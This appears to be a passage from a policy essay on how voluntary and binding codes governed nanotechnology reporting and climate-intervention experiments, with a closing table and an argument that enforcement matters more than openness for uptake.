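### Asking companies to report

Governments asked companies to report which nanomaterials they made or used. The British scheme ran for two years from September 2006 and received 13 submissions, including two from universities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a similar programme in January 2008. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to do more detailed work such as testing. The EPA estimated that the reports left out about 90% of the nanomaterials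 likely to be on sale.

Any company could take part, so restricted entry can't explain the low numbers. Reporting took staff time, risked revealing trade secrets and might attract a regulator's attention, while not reporting had no consequences. The companies most worried about their materials had the most to lose by describing them, so the reports received may also have made the industry look safer than it was.

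France made reporting compulsory in 2013 and received more than 3,000 declarations in the first year. This is not directly comparable with the British figure of 13 submissions in two years, because importers and distributors in France also had to file, and several of them might declare the same material. But these differences can't plausibly explain the whole gap. EPA also eventually concluded that voluntary reporting was not enough, and issued a compulsory rule in 2017.

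### Climate intervention

Climate intervention includes removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Reflecting sunlight raises harder questions of consent, because one country doing it could affect the weather in others.

Five British academics wrote the Oxford Principles in 2009 and submitted them to a parliamentary committee. They proposed that governments regulate climate intervention as a public good, that the public take part in decisions, that researchers publish all their results, that independent experts assess the effects, and that rules be in place before anyone deploys the technology. The committee endorsed the principles in 2010, and the government broadly agreed. The academics called for public participation but wrote the principles with little of it. They acknowledged that the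 principles were general and that others would have to turn them into detailed rules for each technology.

In March 2010, more than 160 invited experts met at Asilomar, hoping to repeat the success of 1975. They agreed that research on climate intervention should continue but did not settle the details. In November the organisers published recommendations on collective benefit, responsibility and liability, open research, repeated assessment, and public involvement and consent. Before the meeting, critics had questioned the independence of the main organiser, whose head had family ties to a company interested in fertilising the ocean. NIH had been ready to adopt the result of the 1975 meeting, but no agency was ready to do the same in 2010.

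The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society for Earth and space researchers, published an ethical framework in October 2024. Its expert advisers wrote the text, and the society invited public comment on a draft. The final principles cover responsible research, climate justice, public participation, transparency and informed governance. They are longer and more detailed than the Oxford Principles, but the main ideas are very similar, even though the two documents were written in different ways.

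None of these three texts seems to have governed an actual experiment, if that means that somebody could have used it to stop one. Other people made the decisions:

- **SPICE, Britain.** Researchers planned to spray water from a balloon about a kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day release particles. Their public funder had a panel judge the plan against five criteria of its own, then postponed the test in 2011 to allow more discussion with the public. The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a patent application related to the technology and partly because there were no clear rules for such tests.
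- **SCoPEx, Sweden.** A Harvard team wanted to fly a balloon in 2021 to test equipment for a later experiment. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.
- **Marine cloud brightening, California.** In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea-salt particles from a museum ship in Alameda. The city halted the work, citing the ship's lease, and the council voted in June not to let it resume, although the city's consultants had found no significant health risk.

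The Oxford Principles may have influenced the dispute over SPICE. They cover patents and public participation, which were both central to it. But the funder's panel had its own criteria and could withhold money, so it is hard to separate the principles' influence from a more general concern about the same issues.

The Alameda case resembles the Cambridge case of 1976. In both cities, scientists thought they had dealt with the risks, residents learned of the work late, and a council used ordinary local powers over health or property. Cambridge's residents spent months on the evidence and then allowed the research, while Alameda's council refused within about two months. Two cases are too few to show that longer deliberation makes people more favourable, but the researchers in Alameda would have lost little by talking to the city before they started.

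Voluntary principles are even less likely to restrain people who don't share the authors' aims. In 2022, an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico and began to sell "cooling credits". The Mexican government announced the following January that it would prohibit such experiments. In 2025, the British research agency ARIA announced grants for small outdoor experiments, on the condition that an environmental assessment be published and local people consulted before any test.

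### Openness, enforcement and uptake

| Text | Who took part | Who could enforce it | What is known of its use and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar statement, 1975 | Invited scientists | NIH, through grants | Became the basis of federal guidelines; effect on accidents unknown |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Nine appointed residents, with public hearings | The city, through fines, closures and later permits | Universities and companies followed it; effect on accidents unknown |
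| DNA screening codes, 2009 | Companies | Large customers, informally | Consortium covers around 80% of orders; disguised orders got past most suppliers |
| DIYbio codes, 2011 | Delegates and some applicants | Nobody | No count of users, no evaluation |
| Asilomar entreaties, 2025 | About 300 selected people | Nobody | Too early to tell |
| Nano Risk Framework, 2007 | A company and a campaign group, then public comment | DuPont, within the company | DuPont used it; ISO report based on it; no independent evaluation found |
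| Responsible Nano Code, 2008 | Mixed working group, then public comment | Nobody | No known list of signatories |
| British and American reporting schemes, 2006–2009 | Any company could report | Nobody | 13 submissions in Britain; 29 organisations in the first year in the US |
| Oxford Principles, 2009 | Five academics | Nobody | Endorsed in Parliament; governed no known experiment |
| Asilomar climate recommendations, 2010 | Invited experts | Nobody | Governed no known experiment |
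| Geophysical Union framework, 2024 | Expert advisers, then public comment | Nobody | Governed no known experiment so far |

The table fits the view that uptake depends more on enforcement than on openness. Invited scientists wrote the Asilomar statement and companies wrote the screening codes, yet both affected everyday work. The Responsible Nano Code and the reporting schemes were more open but achieved much less. Within nanotechnology, the clearest effect came from a text that a company imposed on its own staff.

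Eleven texts are too few to prove this, and they are not a random sample. People remember Asilomar partly because it succeeded, and many forgotten codes may have had an enforcer who lost interest. Cambridge's ordinance lapsed for a while. Expected uptake may also lead to enforcement, since an agency is more likely to adopt rules it thinks people will accept. NIH had helped pay for the 1975 conference and already had a committee ready to use the result.

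The reporting schemes are a better test because governments asked companies for broadly similar information, sometimes with a legal duty to report and sometimes without one. The large difference between Britain and France is the strongest evidence here for enforcement. But this evidence is only about reporting, and a company can submit an accurate form without handling its materials any more safely.

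Public pressure can also lead to enforcement, which this view overlooks. Cambridge got a binding law because residents and dissenting scientists forced a public debate after participants in an invitation-only meeting had treated the issue as settled. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer warn that treating the public merely as consumers whose acceptance is needed has backfired in biotechnology, and the cancelled climate experiments suggest the same. Broad participation may therefore matter most before drafting starts, when it can persuade a council, funder or regulator to act. None of these cases shows that a public comment period on a finished draft had that effect.

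Hardly anyone has checked whether the texts made people safer. The main exception is MIT's test using disguised orders, which required only a list of suppliers, some money and permission. A funder could commission similar tests of other practices, for example by asking a sample of laboratories to show how they would handle a staged spill. The results would be better evidence of a code's value than the number of people who helped to write it.
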